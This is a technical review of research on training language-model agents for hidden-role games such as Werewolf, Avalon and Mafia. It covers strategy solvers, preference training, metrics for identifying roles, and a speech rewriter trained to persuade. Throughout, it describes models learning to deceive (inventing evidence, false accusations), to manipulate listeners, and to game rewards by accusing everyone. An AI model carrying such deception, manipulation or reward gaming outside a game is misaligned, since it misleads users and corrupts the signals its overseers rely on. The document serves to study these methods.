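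In the three-player game they had analysed mathematically, Jin and colleagues also measured how much each player could gain by switching to the best reply to the others. These gains add up to zero at an equilibrium. The total was closer to zero for agents with the trained policy than for agents whose language model chose the tactic, which supports the same conclusion.

Six tactics leave many decisions to the language model. If the tactic is "deceptive accusation", Tom has to accuse someone falsely, but the model still chooses whether to accuse Ruth or Paul and what evidence to invent. Jin and colleagues regard the handmade list as a major limitation, since a different game would need a different list.

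Xu and colleagues tested a similar design in Werewolf. Their agent, inspired by Cicero, used a trained policy to choose among 13 fixed actions, including "claim to be the Seer" and "target Player 0". Playing as the villagers against the candidate-selection agent's Werewolves, it won 27% of games, while the candidate-selection agent won 30%. Fixed actions are too coarse for some situations. For example, when other players accuse a Werewolf's partner, the Werewolf may want to defend the partner, avoid the subject or join the accusation, but none of the 13 actions reliably produces any of these responses.

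### Solving a smaller version of Werewolf

*Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, presents a method that aims to build the list automatically and improve the language model too. The method is called Latent Space Policy Optimization (LSPO), and its "latent space" is a short list of strategies that lie behind many differently worded statements.

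The LSPO paper uses a version of rock-paper-scissors with two added moves, Spock and Lizard, to show how an agent can lose by considering too few options. Each move beats two others and loses to two, so the best strategy is to play each 1/5 of the time. An agent that considers only three options may settle on Rock, Paper and Scissors and play them equally often. An opponent who always plays Spock would then win two games out of three, because Spock beats Rock and Scissors and loses only to Paper. LSPO found the correct strategy in its third round, once its list covered all five moves.

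In Werewolf, each round of LSPO has these steps:

1. **Collect statements.** Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, plays 1,000 games against itself. Whenever a player has to speak, the model writes three different statements and uses one at random.
2. **Group them.** A program converts the statements into embeddings and sorts each role's statements into clusters of similar meaning. The first round uses three clusters for Werewolves and two for every other role, and each later round adds one.
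3. **Solve the smaller game.** Players now choose a cluster instead of writing a speech, while votes and night moves stay the same. Counterfactual regret minimization looks for a good strategy in this game.
4. **Train the language model.** Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce statements from the clusters that the solution favours. The improved model then generates new statements for the next round.

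### One regret update

In counterfactual regret minimization, the *regret* for an action measures how much better a player would have done by always choosing it. After each pass through the game, the algorithm updates the regret for action *a*:

new regret(*a*) = old regret(*a*) + value(*a*) − value(current strategy)

Suppose Ruth, the Seer, has two clusters of statements, one for revealing her role and one for hiding it. Both have a regret of 0.30, so she uses each half the time. With the other players' strategies held fixed, revealing would win 40% of games and hiding 20%, so her current mixture wins 30%. The new regrets are

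revealing: 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.40

hiding: 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.20

The algorithm then chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. Ruth now reveals her role with probability 0.40/0.60, or 2/3, and hides it with probability 1/3. The other players' strategies change as well, so revealing may be worth less on the next pass. Werewolf has too many situations to calculate the regrets in each one, so LSPO trains neural networks to estimate them.

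The fine-tuning step uses *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which takes two responses to the same situation and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The responses come from the three statements in each speaking turn, and the regrets of their clusters determine which is preferred. Xu and colleagues write that a statement with a lower regret is preferred, which contradicts their own formula. In the example, following that rule would train Ruth to hide her role just after the algorithm had found that revealing it works better.

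The appendix resolves the conflict by defining regret as the value of an action minus the value of the current strategy. Actions with higher regret get a higher probability, so fine-tuning has to prefer statements with higher regret if the language model is to match that strategy. The sentence in the main text probably relies on the everyday meaning of regret, in which people prefer choices they regret less. In the algorithm, high regret means that the player should have chosen the action more often. LSPO's results improved from round to round, which would be surprising if the experiment had trained the model on the wrong statements.

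### What LSPO gained

Xu and colleagues tested several agents against the final version of LSPO, playing 100 games for each side:

| Agent | Wins as villagers | Wins as Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (prompts only) | 16% ± 6 | 58% ± 15 |
| Cicero-like agent with 13 fixed actions | 21% ± 4 | 66% ± 6 |
| Candidate-selection agent | 25% ± 8 | 69% ± 12 |
| LSPO, round 1 | 18% ± 9 | 54% ± 13 |
| LSPO, round 2 | 23% ± 12 | 63% ± 9 |
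| LSPO, round 3 | **27% ± 11** | **73% ± 11** |

The improvement over the three rounds is clearest for the Werewolves, whose win rate rose by 19 points. The Seer's speeches also became more varied. By the last round, a Seer who strongly suspected someone would ask all the villagers to vote together for that player.

The experiment doesn't show that LSPO plays better than the older candidate-selection agent. Its win rate is only 2 percentage points higher as villagers and 4 points higher as Werewolves, and the error ranges overlap almost completely. Establishing a difference between 25% and 27% at two standard errors would take about 3,800 games with each agent. After one round, LSPO won less often than the older agent.

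Xu and colleagues also tested a version that solved the smaller game but left the language model unchanged. It won 25% of games as villagers and 63% as Werewolves, compared with 30% and 70% for a version with one round of fine-tuning. The ranges for the two versions also overlap, so fine-tuning plausibly helps, but this is uncertain.

The smaller game may also leave out distinctions that matter. "Tom is lying, vote for him" and "Paul is lying, vote for him" have similar meanings and could easily end up in the same cluster, though only one of them helps Ruth. With two to four clusters for each village role, the solver can learn when to accuse but may not learn whom to accuse, and that choice still depends on the language model.

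### Training decisions and speech together

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, argue against separating strategy from speech. They say that a separate planner has to reduce a rich conversation to a few structured facts, and that its decisions may not fit the speeches that follow. They therefore trained one model to make the decisions and write the speeches. Before each speech, the model states which role it will present, its assessment of each player and which player the others should vote for. It writes the speech in the same response, so training adjusts the plan and the wording together.

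They used a nine-player game with three Werewolves, three Villagers, a Seer, a Witch and a Guard, who protects one player each night. The Werewolves win by killing either all the ordinary Villagers or all the special roles.

Training began with imitation. Seventeen experienced players recorded 331 games and wrote down the reasons for their decisions. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on this material, with 14 and 72 billion parameters. The models then played against a varied pool of other models, and a program labeled individual responses as acceptable or unacceptable. These are some of the rules:

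| Response | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Witch's potions | Saves someone on the first night, or later poisons a Werewolf | Saves nobody on the first night, or later poisons a villager |
| Villager's vote | Helps eliminate a Werewolf | Helps eliminate a villager, abstains, or departs from the real Seer's vote |
| Villager's speech | Attracts no votes against the speaker | The group votes the speaker out |
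| Werewolf's speech | The speaker survives the vote | The group votes the speaker out, or more than half the villagers vote against the speaker |
| Any speech | Agrees with the known facts | Contradicts them |

For the last rule, a strong language model such as GPT-4o compares the speech with the game record. The other rules need only the roles and the votes.

These labels give much more specific feedback than a win or a loss, but they also reflect opinions about good play. They count abstaining as a mistake, although it is sometimes the better choice. They also depend on facts the player didn't have, so a Witch with good reasons to suspect Paul gets an unacceptable label for poisoning him if he turns out to be innocent. Over many games, sound reasoning should still earn acceptable labels more often than guessing.

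The rules for speeches mostly reward avoiding suspicion. If Kate says nothing useful and nobody votes against her, her speech counts as acceptable. If Ruth correctly accuses Tom but he turns most of the villagers against her, her speech counts as unacceptable. By contrast, the belief-change reward in Among Us gave a crewmate credit for shifting the others' suspicion towards the imposter.

### Learning from single labeled responses

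DPO needs two responses to the same situation, but a player in a normal game speaks only once per turn. Ye and colleagues therefore used *Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO), which learns from single responses. For each response, let

*r* = ln(π/π₀)

where π is the probability that the trained model gives to the response and π₀ is the probability from the model before this stage. Let *z* be the model's average drift from its starting point. Training increases

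0.7 × σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for an acceptable response

1.0 × σ(β(*z* − *r*)) for an unacceptable one

Here β controls how sharply the score reacts, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model improves its score by making acceptable responses more probable and unacceptable ones less so. Since σ flattens at both ends, the score improves little from further changes to a response's probability once it has already moved a long way. The data contained 12,000 acceptable and 8,000 unacceptable responses, so the weights of 0.7 and 1.0 give the two groups nearly equal influence (weighted totals of 8,400 and 8,000).

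KTO trains the model on a fixed set of recorded responses, not on new games played as the model changes. Ye and colleagues describe this as similar to offline reinforcement learning and expect that learning during play could achieve more. Jiang and colleagues later trained a single model during play.

Ye and colleagues also tried labeling every response from a winning player as acceptable and every response from a losing player as unacceptable. These labels brought no benefit, as the resulting 14B model won 47% of its games against the model trained only by imitation. A model trained on the detailed labels beat the one trained on results in 58% of games. Outcome rewards did succeed in the experiments by He and colleagues, but there the model kept generating new games, and training compared replays of the same deal. Ye and colleagues had 20,000 labeled responses and no replays to separate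 good decisions from lucky ones.

In another comparison, a 14B model trained on self-play data tied exactly with the standard 14B version when they played each other. Against GPT-4o, the self-play model won 44% of games and the standard version won 63%. This fits Xu and colleagues' result with varied opponents, but GPT-4o had been in the standard version's training pool, so part of the advantage may come from familiarity.

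### What tournaments between agents can show

The 72B model won an average of 61% of its games in a tournament of seven agents. One model controlled all the villagers and another all the Werewolves, with 50 games each way for every pair:

| Opponent | Wins by the KTO-trained 72B model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% |
| Imitation-trained Qwen, 72B | 58% |
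| Two-stage agent | 53% |
| Imitation-trained Qwen, 14B | 51% |
| Itself | 50% |

Having each agent play both sides removes the advantage of an easier role, which matters in a game where one side may win 70% of the time. The large gaps in the table are convincing evidence that one agent beats another under the same rules. But with 100 games, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the results against the two-stage agent and the smaller Qwen model are consistent with equal strength.

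The two-stage agent is the most relevant opponent, because it uses reinforcement learning for decisions and a language model for speech. Ye and colleagues report that their model did 10.9% better, but this compares the two agents' *average* win rates, 61% and 55%. In direct play, their model won 53 to 47. The two-stage agent was strong as villagers and weak as Werewolves, where they found it too aggressive and sometimes contradictory. They expected this kind of failure from separating plans and speeches. But the agents also differ in their training data and language models, so even a clear win wouldn't have shown that joint training was the reason.

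A model's average win rate also depends on which models take part, and so can the rankings. Leaving out the 72B model's games against itself and GPT-4o mini would lower its average from 61% to 58%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o mini in 77% of games and GPT-4o did so in 56%, so a tournament full of weak players like GPT-4o mini would favour Claude, even though GPT-4o won 66% of its games against Claude.

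Results can even form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. GPT-4o beat the two-stage agent (56%), the two-stage agent beat the 14B imitation model (58%), and the imitation model beat GPT-4o (56%). These margins are small enough to be due to chance, but if the circle is real, no single ranking can describe the agents' strength.

Several opponents in this tournament, including GPT-4o and the imitation-trained Qwen models, had also played in the training games. The 61% therefore partly reflects how well the model learned to play with and against familiar agents. Opponents from outside the training pool, such as the human players that Ye and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both recruited, are a better test of general skill.

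Teams whose members are all the same model may also have an advantage because they readily follow one another. In one game He and colleagues recorded, trained villagers repeated most of their Seer's speech word for word and voted out a Werewolf, which required them to trust the Seer but not to deduce anything themselves. Ye and colleagues also ran 260 games with models randomly assigned to seats, and rated each model with TrueSkill, which estimates individual skill from team results. Their 72B model had the highest rating in these games too, so its success did not depend on having copies of itself as teammates.

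## Training players to identify hidden roles

Villagers win by voting out the right players, so several studies train or test that skill directly. But a model can score higher on some metrics without identifying anyone's role, for example by suspecting everyone, and even a real improvement may come from what the other players say.

### Four ways to grade a guess

The listening loss in Among Us is based on the probability that a crewmate assigns to the true imposter. With four other players alive, a crewmate with no evidence would assign each a probability of 0.25. The loss reflects small shifts in suspicion, but researchers need access to the model's probabilities to use it.

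The other measures need only the model's answers or votes. *Accuracy over all players* asks for a verdict of good or evil on everyone and counts the correct ones. The formula for *F1*, the score for a list of suspects, is

F1 = 2 × correct names / (names on the list + hidden players)

Suppose Ruth, Ines and Paul are good, Tom and Max are evil, and an outside observer has to judge all five:

| The observer suspects | Accuracy | F1 |
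|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 0 |
| Everybody | 40% | 0.57 |
| Tom | 80% | 0.67 |
| Tom and Ruth | 60% | 0.50 |
| Tom and Max | 100% | 1.00 |

Labeling every player good gives 60% accuracy, the same as correctly suspecting Tom and wrongly suspecting Ruth. Under F1, an empty list of suspects scores zero, but long lists score too high. For example, suspecting everyone scores higher than suspecting only Tom and Ruth.

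The choice of metric matters when it is also the training reward. With no evidence, an observer should give each player a 40% chance of being evil. The observer then maximizes expected reward by suspecting nobody if the reward is accuracy, but by suspecting everybody if it is F1, because naming two players at random earns an F1 of only 0.40 on average.

Each vote names one player, so neither trick can raise *accusation accuracy*, the share of votes that name a hidden player. The chance rate still varies with the proportion of hidden players. A villager who votes at random names a Werewolf half the time if two of the four other survivors are Werewolves, but a crewmate who votes at random names the imposter a quarter of the time if there is one among four others.

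### Learning from recorded games

Zhang and colleagues trained models to identify roles without having to play. The model reads part of a game's transcript and answers a question about it, and the reward depends on the answer. In Avalon, it decides which side each player is on. In Werewolf, it lists the Werewolves, and the score is F1. These are the approximate scores early and late in training:

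| Model | Avalon, accuracy | Werewolf, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 → 0.78 | 0.46 → 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 → 0.71 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.33 → 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | unfinished | 0.29 → 0.38 |

The paper includes an Avalon curve for DeepSeek-7B but calls it a placeholder until a stable run is complete, so it isn't evidence yet. The delay arose because, in early runs, changes to the reward made the model better at identifying evil players but worse at identifying good ones, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore switched to rewarding plain accuracy, although an unsure model scores best on that measure by calling everyone good.

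The paper doesn't state how many players the transcripts involve, so the trivial baselines depend on the number assumed. Calling everyone good scores 0.60 in a five-player Avalon game and between 0.57 and 0.67 in the standard games with six to ten players. Qwen2.5-7B started below all of these baselines and finished well above them, which is clear evidence of learning. The other three completed models finished at 0.69 to 0.71, about ten points above the five-player baseline but only a few points above the six-player one.

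The Werewolf results are more mixed. In a six-player game with two Werewolves, a villager who lists all five other players gets an F1 of 0.57, and one who lists two at random averages 0.40. In a nine-player game with three Werewolves, listing all eight others gives 0.55, and listing three at random averages 0.38. Both Qwen2.5 models ended above these baselines. Qwen3-4B, GLM-4-9B and DeepSeek-7B improved, but they would have scored higher by listing everybody, assuming the task allowed it.

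Zhang and colleagues also tracked how Qwen2.5-7B's scores changed as a game went on:

| Evidence so far | Avalon, accuracy | Werewolf, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First mission or day | 0.58 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.53 |
| Second | 0.48 → 0.85 | 0.38 → 0.68 |
| Third | 0.41 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.75 |

Before training, the model did worse when it had more to read, and by the third mission it was less accurate than tossing a coin for each player. Part of the improvement may therefore come from coping with long transcripts and giving a readable answer. But the trained model did better after two or three missions than after one. Because no players leave an Avalon game, always calling everyone good would not produce this improvement. This is the study's best evidence that training taught a model to use information as it accumulates.

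The rise in Werewolf from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third day looks similar but is harder to interpret, because players leave the game. In a nine-player game with three Werewolves where every night kill succeeds, only four players are alive on the third day, and the game would already be over unless the village had voted out two Werewolves. If the rules reveal the roles of eliminated players and the correct answer still includes them, a villager can list those two and score 0.80 without suspecting the third. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their task works this way. A score for living players only would show whether players got better at identifying Werewolves who are still hidden.

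The improvement in Werewolf appeared in every run when Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. Between the first and last 20 updates, the reward rose by 20, 17, 36 and 15 percentage points. The answers didn't become consistently longer, so length doesn't explain the improvement. Its size is uncertain, because the largest gain was more than twice the smallest and all these figures come from training rather than a separate test.

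When Zhang and colleagues later rewarded identification and influence together in complete six-player Werewolf games, the identification score rose from about 0.05 to 0.70. A score of 0.05 is far below random guessing, so some of the increase must come from the model learning to produce a usable list.

### How a reward for good reasoning can fail

A model could name the right suspects for bad reasons, so rewarding its reasoning as well seems sensible. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AVCORP* and found that most of their original rewards soon stopped being useful.

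AVCORP is a collection of 250 simulated five-player Avalon games, with 5,000 messages in total. The games have no Merlin or Assassin. One good player is the Investigator, who has to find the two evil players among the other four. Language models wrote the dialogue, following assigned tactics such as sharing evidence, cherry-picking or reversing an accusation.

After every round, the Investigator fills in a structured report. For each player, it gives one explanation assuming the player is good and another assuming the player is evil, then chooses between them. It then rates its suspicion on a five-step scale from Minimal to Extreme and describes what the player believes. For strong suspects, it also describes what they want others to believe. The report ends with a public statement and a list of suspects.

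Saad and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate reports that GPT-5.4 had written. They then used GRPO, sampling 16 reports for each situation and adding up five equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1:

| Part of the report | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Format | All fields are present | The statement must also have content, and the stated depth of reasoning must match the report |
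| Explanations | Both explanations and a choice are present for every player | Share of players for whom the choice is correct |
| Suspicion | 0.6 for using valid levels, plus up to 0.4 for rating the evil players Strong or Extreme | Share of evil–good pairs in which the evil player has the higher rating (a tie counts half) |
| Beliefs | Beliefs are present for every player, with the deeper kind only for strong suspects | Unchanged |
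| List of suspects | F1 | Unchanged |

Four of the five original rewards *saturated* during training, reaching a level where they could hardly rise further. A model could earn the maximum explanation and suspicion rewards without identifying the evil players. For the explanation reward, it only had to fill in every field. The suspicion reward used the true roles but did not penalize high ratings for good players, so a model could maximize it by rating everyone Extreme.

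The formulas show how little accuracy was worth. These are the expected totals for complete, well-formed reports, out of a maximum of 5:

| The Investigator | Original rewards | Revised rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Names the correct pair | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Knows one evil player and guesses the other | 4.53 | 4.00 |
| Suspects all four players equally | 4.67 | 3.67 |
| Guesses a pair at random | 4.30 | 3.50 |

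Under the original rewards, an Investigator who had identified one evil player could gain by accusing everyone. The revised rewards reverse this by penalizing the Investigator for calling good players evil and for rating them as high as the evil ones.

The trained models behaved as these totals would predict. Saad and colleagues tested them on 25 games that they had kept out of training, using the suspect list from the final round. All but the last two rows show results for models that produce the report described above, and the results after training are averages over three runs:

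| Investigator | Names exactly the correct pair | F1 | Players named per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 24% | 0.58 | 0.7 |
| After imitation | 36–39% | 0.69–0.70 | 1.5 |
| After GRPO, original rewards | 33% | 0.78 | 3.0 |
| After GRPO, revised rewards | 64% | 0.86 | 2.0 |
| Names everybody | 0% | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| Names two at random | 17% | 0.50 | 2.0 |

With the original rewards, GRPO raised F1 but did not help the model name the correct pair. The model named about three suspects per round, although every game has exactly two evil players. With the revised rewards, it named about two and found the correct pair nearly twice as often. Its success rate ranged from 60% to 68% across the three runs with revised rewards and from 24% to 44% across the three with original rewards, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

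A second version of the model also had to name the tactic behind each message, with an extra reward for getting it right. It solved 18 of the 25 games (72%), as many as Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard error of its success rate is about 9 percentage points, and Saad and colleagues trained this version only once, so the ranking of these three models is uncertain.

Random guessing is also too easy a baseline for these games, because failed missions provide evidence without any dialogue. In one game, the Investigator, who is good, went on a failed mission with one other player, who therefore had to be evil. The remaining three players then failed a mission together, which left three possible pairs. Choosing at random among the pairs that fit the mission results would solve about 32% of all 250 games. The model trained with the original rewards did no better than that,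 so it may have learned nothing useful from the discussion. The model trained with the revised rewards did much better than the mission results alone would allow.

The test also has to keep the answer out of the model's input. In each round, the model receives its own earlier reports. When Saad and colleagues gave it the reference reports from earlier rounds instead, even the untrained model solved 72% of the games. Copying the list of suspects from the previous reference report would have solved 18 of the 25 games.

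The simulated games may contain patterns that wouldn't occur elsewhere. A program chose the votes using fixed probabilities that depended on the players' roles, and some tactics were available only to evil players. A detector can learn these patterns without getting better at judging real deception. The comparison between the two reward sets is more reliable because all the models read the same games.

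### Accusations in live games

He and colleagues never rewarded their models for identifying roles, only for winning. Even so, their Qwen3-4B players on the majority side became much better at voting for hidden players:

| | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41% | 38% |
| After imitation | 63% | 47% |
| After 180 updates of outcome training | 82% | 64% |
| After 240 updates | 91% | 65% |

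On the first vote, a majority player who chooses at random among the others picks a hidden player 40–50% of the time in Werewolf, 40% in Undercover and 25% in Insider. The untrained model's 41% could therefore be little better than guessing, but 82% is clearly better. In the held-out games, the corresponding chance rates are 33% in Spyfall and 25% in Chameleon. The last 60 updates added 9 points on the trained games and almost nothing on the held-out ones, which suggests that by then the model was learning habits specific to the games it practised.

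The increase on the trained games was repeatable. In ten runs with a lighter training recipe, the share of votes on hidden players ended between 76% and 82%. The share also rose on the held-out games in nine of those runs.

Latent Space Policy Optimization trains a Werewolf model on statements from favourable strategies. It also improved role identification, though it did not reward it. Xu and colleagues asked players to predict everyone's role before each vote. The village side's accuracy in identifying Werewolves rose from 0.59 in the first round of training to 0.66 in the second and 0.72 in the third, with error ranges of 0.06 to 0.09.

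In the paper's results, identification improved by 10 to 15 points for all four roles, with the largest gain for ordinary Villagers (from 0.67 to 0.82), although the paper states that identification of the Werewolves and the Seer improved most. Such similar gains could mean that the discussion had become clearer overall. This explanation is more plausible because the training adjusted what players say, not their predictions.

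### Inference, teammates and liars

Players can vote more accurately because they reason better, because their teammates tell them more, or because the hidden side lies less convincingly. Suppose villagers Ruth, Ines and Paul are playing against two Werewolves, Tom and Max, and Ruth has learned that Tom is a Werewolf. If she keeps this to herself, she votes for Tom while Ines and Paul guess, each picking a Werewolf half the time, so on average 67% of the village's votes are correct. If she tells them and they believe her, all three vote for Tom and 100% of the votes are correct, although nobody has become better at working out who is lying.

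Something similar probably happened in He and colleagues' Werewolf games. The share of Seers' speeches that announced an inspection rose from 35% after imitation to 63% after 180 updates, and the share of votes in which all the villagers agreed rose from 35% to 64%.

Weaker lying is a less likely explanation there, because the hidden side was always the same untrained Gemma-3-27B. Xu and colleagues also kept the opponent fixed when they compared rounds of training. But in both studies, the trained model controlled the whole village, so the listeners' teammates changed along with them. A fixed opponent can also speak differently under pressure. For example, a Werewolf has to invent a defence when the Seer accuses it.

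Accuracy can also vary when the detector stays the same. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of Mafia games and asked it to name the two mafia members. It found at least one of them in 59% of the human games, compared with 40% for random guessing, and in 52% of the games between GPT-4o agents, compared with 38% for random guessing.

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than humans, but the evidence for this is weak. The 6-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 7, and many of the transcripts are longer or shorter versions of the same games. On the fourth day, the detector did better on the GPT-4o games than on the human games (78% compared with 63%), although there were only nine GPT-4o transcripts and eight human ones. The conversations also differed in ways unrelated to deception. GPT-4o's messages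 averaged 110 words and the humans' averaged 6.

A better way to separate the explanations is to mix different models across the roles. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, did this in a four-player game called Mini-Mafia. The mafia member kills one of two villagers, and the detective learns who the mafia member is. The three survivors then discuss and vote, so the result depends mainly on whether the remaining villager believes the detective. If *p* is the mafia's chance of winning, their model says

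ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v*(*m* − *d*)

where *m* is the mafia member's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. The formula shows why a single win rate can't identify the cause of an improvement. In these invented examples, three different changes have exactly the same effect:

| | *v* | *m* | *d* | Village wins |
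|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| The villager reads others better | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 73% |
| The detective speaks more clearly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| The mafia member lies less well | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |

Costa and Vicente estimated the three skills for ten models from 14,000 games and found that a model good at one skill was not always good at the others. Grok 3 Mini was the best detector, voting correctly 86% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 Mini was the best at disclosing. As the detective, it revealed what it knew in the first round of discussion in nearly every game, whereas Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal its role at all in 70% of games.

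The formula also predicted results for combinations that the researchers had left out when fitting it, with errors 77% smaller than those from always predicting an even game. But at least two of the three players in every combination used the same model, so the experiment didn't test games between three different models.

Researchers could apply the same design to training by filling each of three roles (listener, informed teammate and hidden player) with the model from either before or after training, which gives eight combinations. With 800 games per combination, a 5-point difference between two combinations would equal two standard errors. The 6,400 games would be about as many as He and colleagues used in 22 training updates.

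A simpler test would isolate inference. Researchers could cut off transcripts of recorded games just before the vote and have the model vote on them before and after training. Since the speeches would be identical, any difference in the votes would have to come from how the model read the discussion.

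## Training players to inform and sway the others

A villager who has identified a Werewolf still has to persuade the other players to vote that player out. The belief-change reward in Among Us trained this skill by polling the listeners after every message, which requires access to their probabilities. Zheng Zhang and colleagues wanted to train speakers for games between commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, whose probabilities they couldn't read, so *The Stackelberg Speaker* uses an open model as a stand-in for the next player to speak.

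The title refers to Stackelberg competition, an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. Here the current speaker is the leader and the next speaker is the follower.

### Scoring a message by the next reply

Each training example is one speaking turn from a recorded game:

1. A commercial model in the speaker's role writes three replies it would like to hear from the next player and three it would not. It also drafts a message.
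2. Qwen2.5-7B, the only model that training changes, rewrites the draft in eight ways.
3. A frozen Qwen2.5-72B takes the next player's role, reads each rewrite and assigns a probability to each of the six replies. It knows the next player's true role, although the speaker doesn't.
4. GRPO makes the higher-scoring rewrites more probable.

The reward for a rewrite is

*R* = Σ ln *P*(wanted reply) − Σ ln *P*(unwanted reply)

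where each sum covers three replies.

Suppose Ruth knows that Tom is a Werewolf, and Ines speaks next. This simplified example has one wanted reply from Ines ("I believe Ruth and will vote for Tom"), one unwanted reply ("Ruth is rushing us"), and three rewrites of Ruth's draft. The probabilities are invented, and real probabilities for whole replies are far smaller.

| Rewrite | Wanted reply | Unwanted reply | Reward | Advantage |
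|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom is a Werewolf. Vote for him." | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | −1.25 |
| "I checked Tom last night. He is a Werewolf." | 0.006 | 0.002 | 1.10 | +0.05 |
| "I checked Tom. Ines, will you help me vote him out?" | 0.008 | 0.001 | 2.08 | +1.20 |

The second rewrite makes the wanted reply three times as likely as the first does, but GRPO hardly reinforces it because the third makes that reply even more likely.

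Zheng Zhang and colleagues trained one rewriter per game on 4,000 speaking turns. During play, the agent only drafts a message and rewrites it once.

### What the rewriter gained

The researchers attached the rewriter to existing agents and ran 500 matches of each game, drawing the players at random from six agents. These are the win rates without and with the rewriter:

| Game and original agent | Majority side | Hidden side | Overall |
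|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, LSPO | 24.9% → 29.1% | 72.8% → 84.2% | 38.6% → 44.7% |
| Werewolf, ReAct | 17.5% → 22.6% | 79.0% → 82.1% | 35.0% → 39.7% |
| Avalon, Strategist | 77.6% → 78.5% | 27.0% → 35.2% | 57.4% → 61.3% |
| Avalon, ReAct | 70.5% → 73.1% | 16.0% → 30.9% | 48.7% → 56.4% |
| One Night Werewolf, trained tactics | 54.2% → 55.2% | 47.4% → 50.6% | 48.5% → 51.5% |
| One Night Werewolf, ReAct | 56.1% → 61.7% | 40.0% → 39.6% | 43.1% → 45.1% |

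ReAct is a plain prompting method. Strategist writes its Avalon strategies as code. "Trained tactics" refers to the agent by Jin and colleagues that picks from six ways of speaking.

Eleven of the twelve results for individual sides improved. The exception, the Werewolf side in One Night Werewolf, fell by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The overall gains over the strongest original agents are also uncertain. If each agent filled a sixth of the seats, the standard error of these differences is about 3 points or slightly more. The gain in Werewolf is then about two standard errors, and the other two gains are about one standard error each.

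The overall figures for One Night Werewolf don't fit the game's rules. The game has one Werewolf and four villagers, so an agent should play about 80% of its games on the village side. But the totals match the other columns only if about 80% were on the Werewolf side. With 80% on the village side, the trained-tactics agent would improve by less than 1.5 points instead of 3. Alternatively, Zheng Zhang and colleagues may have swapped the two column labels.

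The gains were much larger when everyone on a side used the rewriter. In these matches the opponents used ReAct, and each win rate comes from 50 games:

| Speeches | Werewolf: village | Werewolf: Werewolves | Avalon: good | Avalon: evil | One Night: village | One Night: Werewolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct alone | 18% | 80% | 72% | 16% | 56% | 40% |
| Rewritten by untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 82% | 70% | 20% | 60% | 44% |
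| Trained on unwanted replies only | 18% | 80% | 72% | 20% | 54% | 40% |
| Trained on wanted replies only | 46% | 82% | 74% | 42% | 70% | 50% |
| Trained on both | 52% | 88% | 72% | 50% | 76% | 46% |

Asking an untrained model to make the speeches more persuasive achieved little, so the benefit came from training. Nearly all of it came from training the speaker to make wanted replies more likely, rather than unwanted ones less likely. Making a helpful reply more likely requires a more specific message, because there are many ways to make a particular unwanted reply less likely, such as changing the subject, and most of them don't help.

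Avalon's good side gained nothing in these matches. This may be because a more persuasive Merlin is easier for the Assassin to recognize, but the study doesn't report how often the Assassin guessed correctly.

The rewriter also needs a good draft. When Qwen2.5-7B received the same training but wrote its own speeches, it won 18% of its games as villagers, up from 10% before training. That only matched Gemini 2.5 Flash's win rate without a rewriter.

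### The limits of one stand-in listener

The next speaker is often the wrong person to persuade. For example, Ruth may need the votes of Ines, Paul and Kate, but if Tom speaks after her, her reward depends on what he says. Zheng Zhang and colleagues argue that each reply influences the next, so changing the first reply reasonably approximates changing the whole discussion. This is plausible when early support makes others join in, but less convincing when the next speaker is an opponent who will contradict the player whatever happens.

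One of their own examples, from Avalon, shows the problem. An evil player asks the others to approve a mission team that includes him. The next speaker agrees, but he is the Assassin, the first player's partner, and already had every reason to agree. The Assassin's public support might still sway the good players, but his reply doesn't show that the message persuaded anyone.

The stand-in may also react differently from the real listener. To check this, the researchers compared the next player's actual replies in Werewolf with the wanted ones, using embeddings to measure similarity in meaning. Similarity rose from 0.53 before training to 0.73 afterwards, so the rewriter did affect models other than its stand-in. However, "I will vote for Tom" and "I won't vote for Tom" can have similar embeddings, and the researchers don't report the similarity to the unwanted replies. Part of the increase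 could come from the next player staying on the same subject.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a single 8-billion-parameter listener also made it more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen models of similar size. Larger listeners may be harder to fool. Yang and colleagues measured how models' suspicion of a player changed when a Werewolf the models already distrusted accused that player. Suspicion rose in models of up to 4 billion parameters (+0.30 on their scale) and fell slightly in models with at least 30 billion (−0.12). A speaker trained on a gullible listener could therefore learn accusations that fail against a less gullible one.

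### Steering votes in One Night Werewolf

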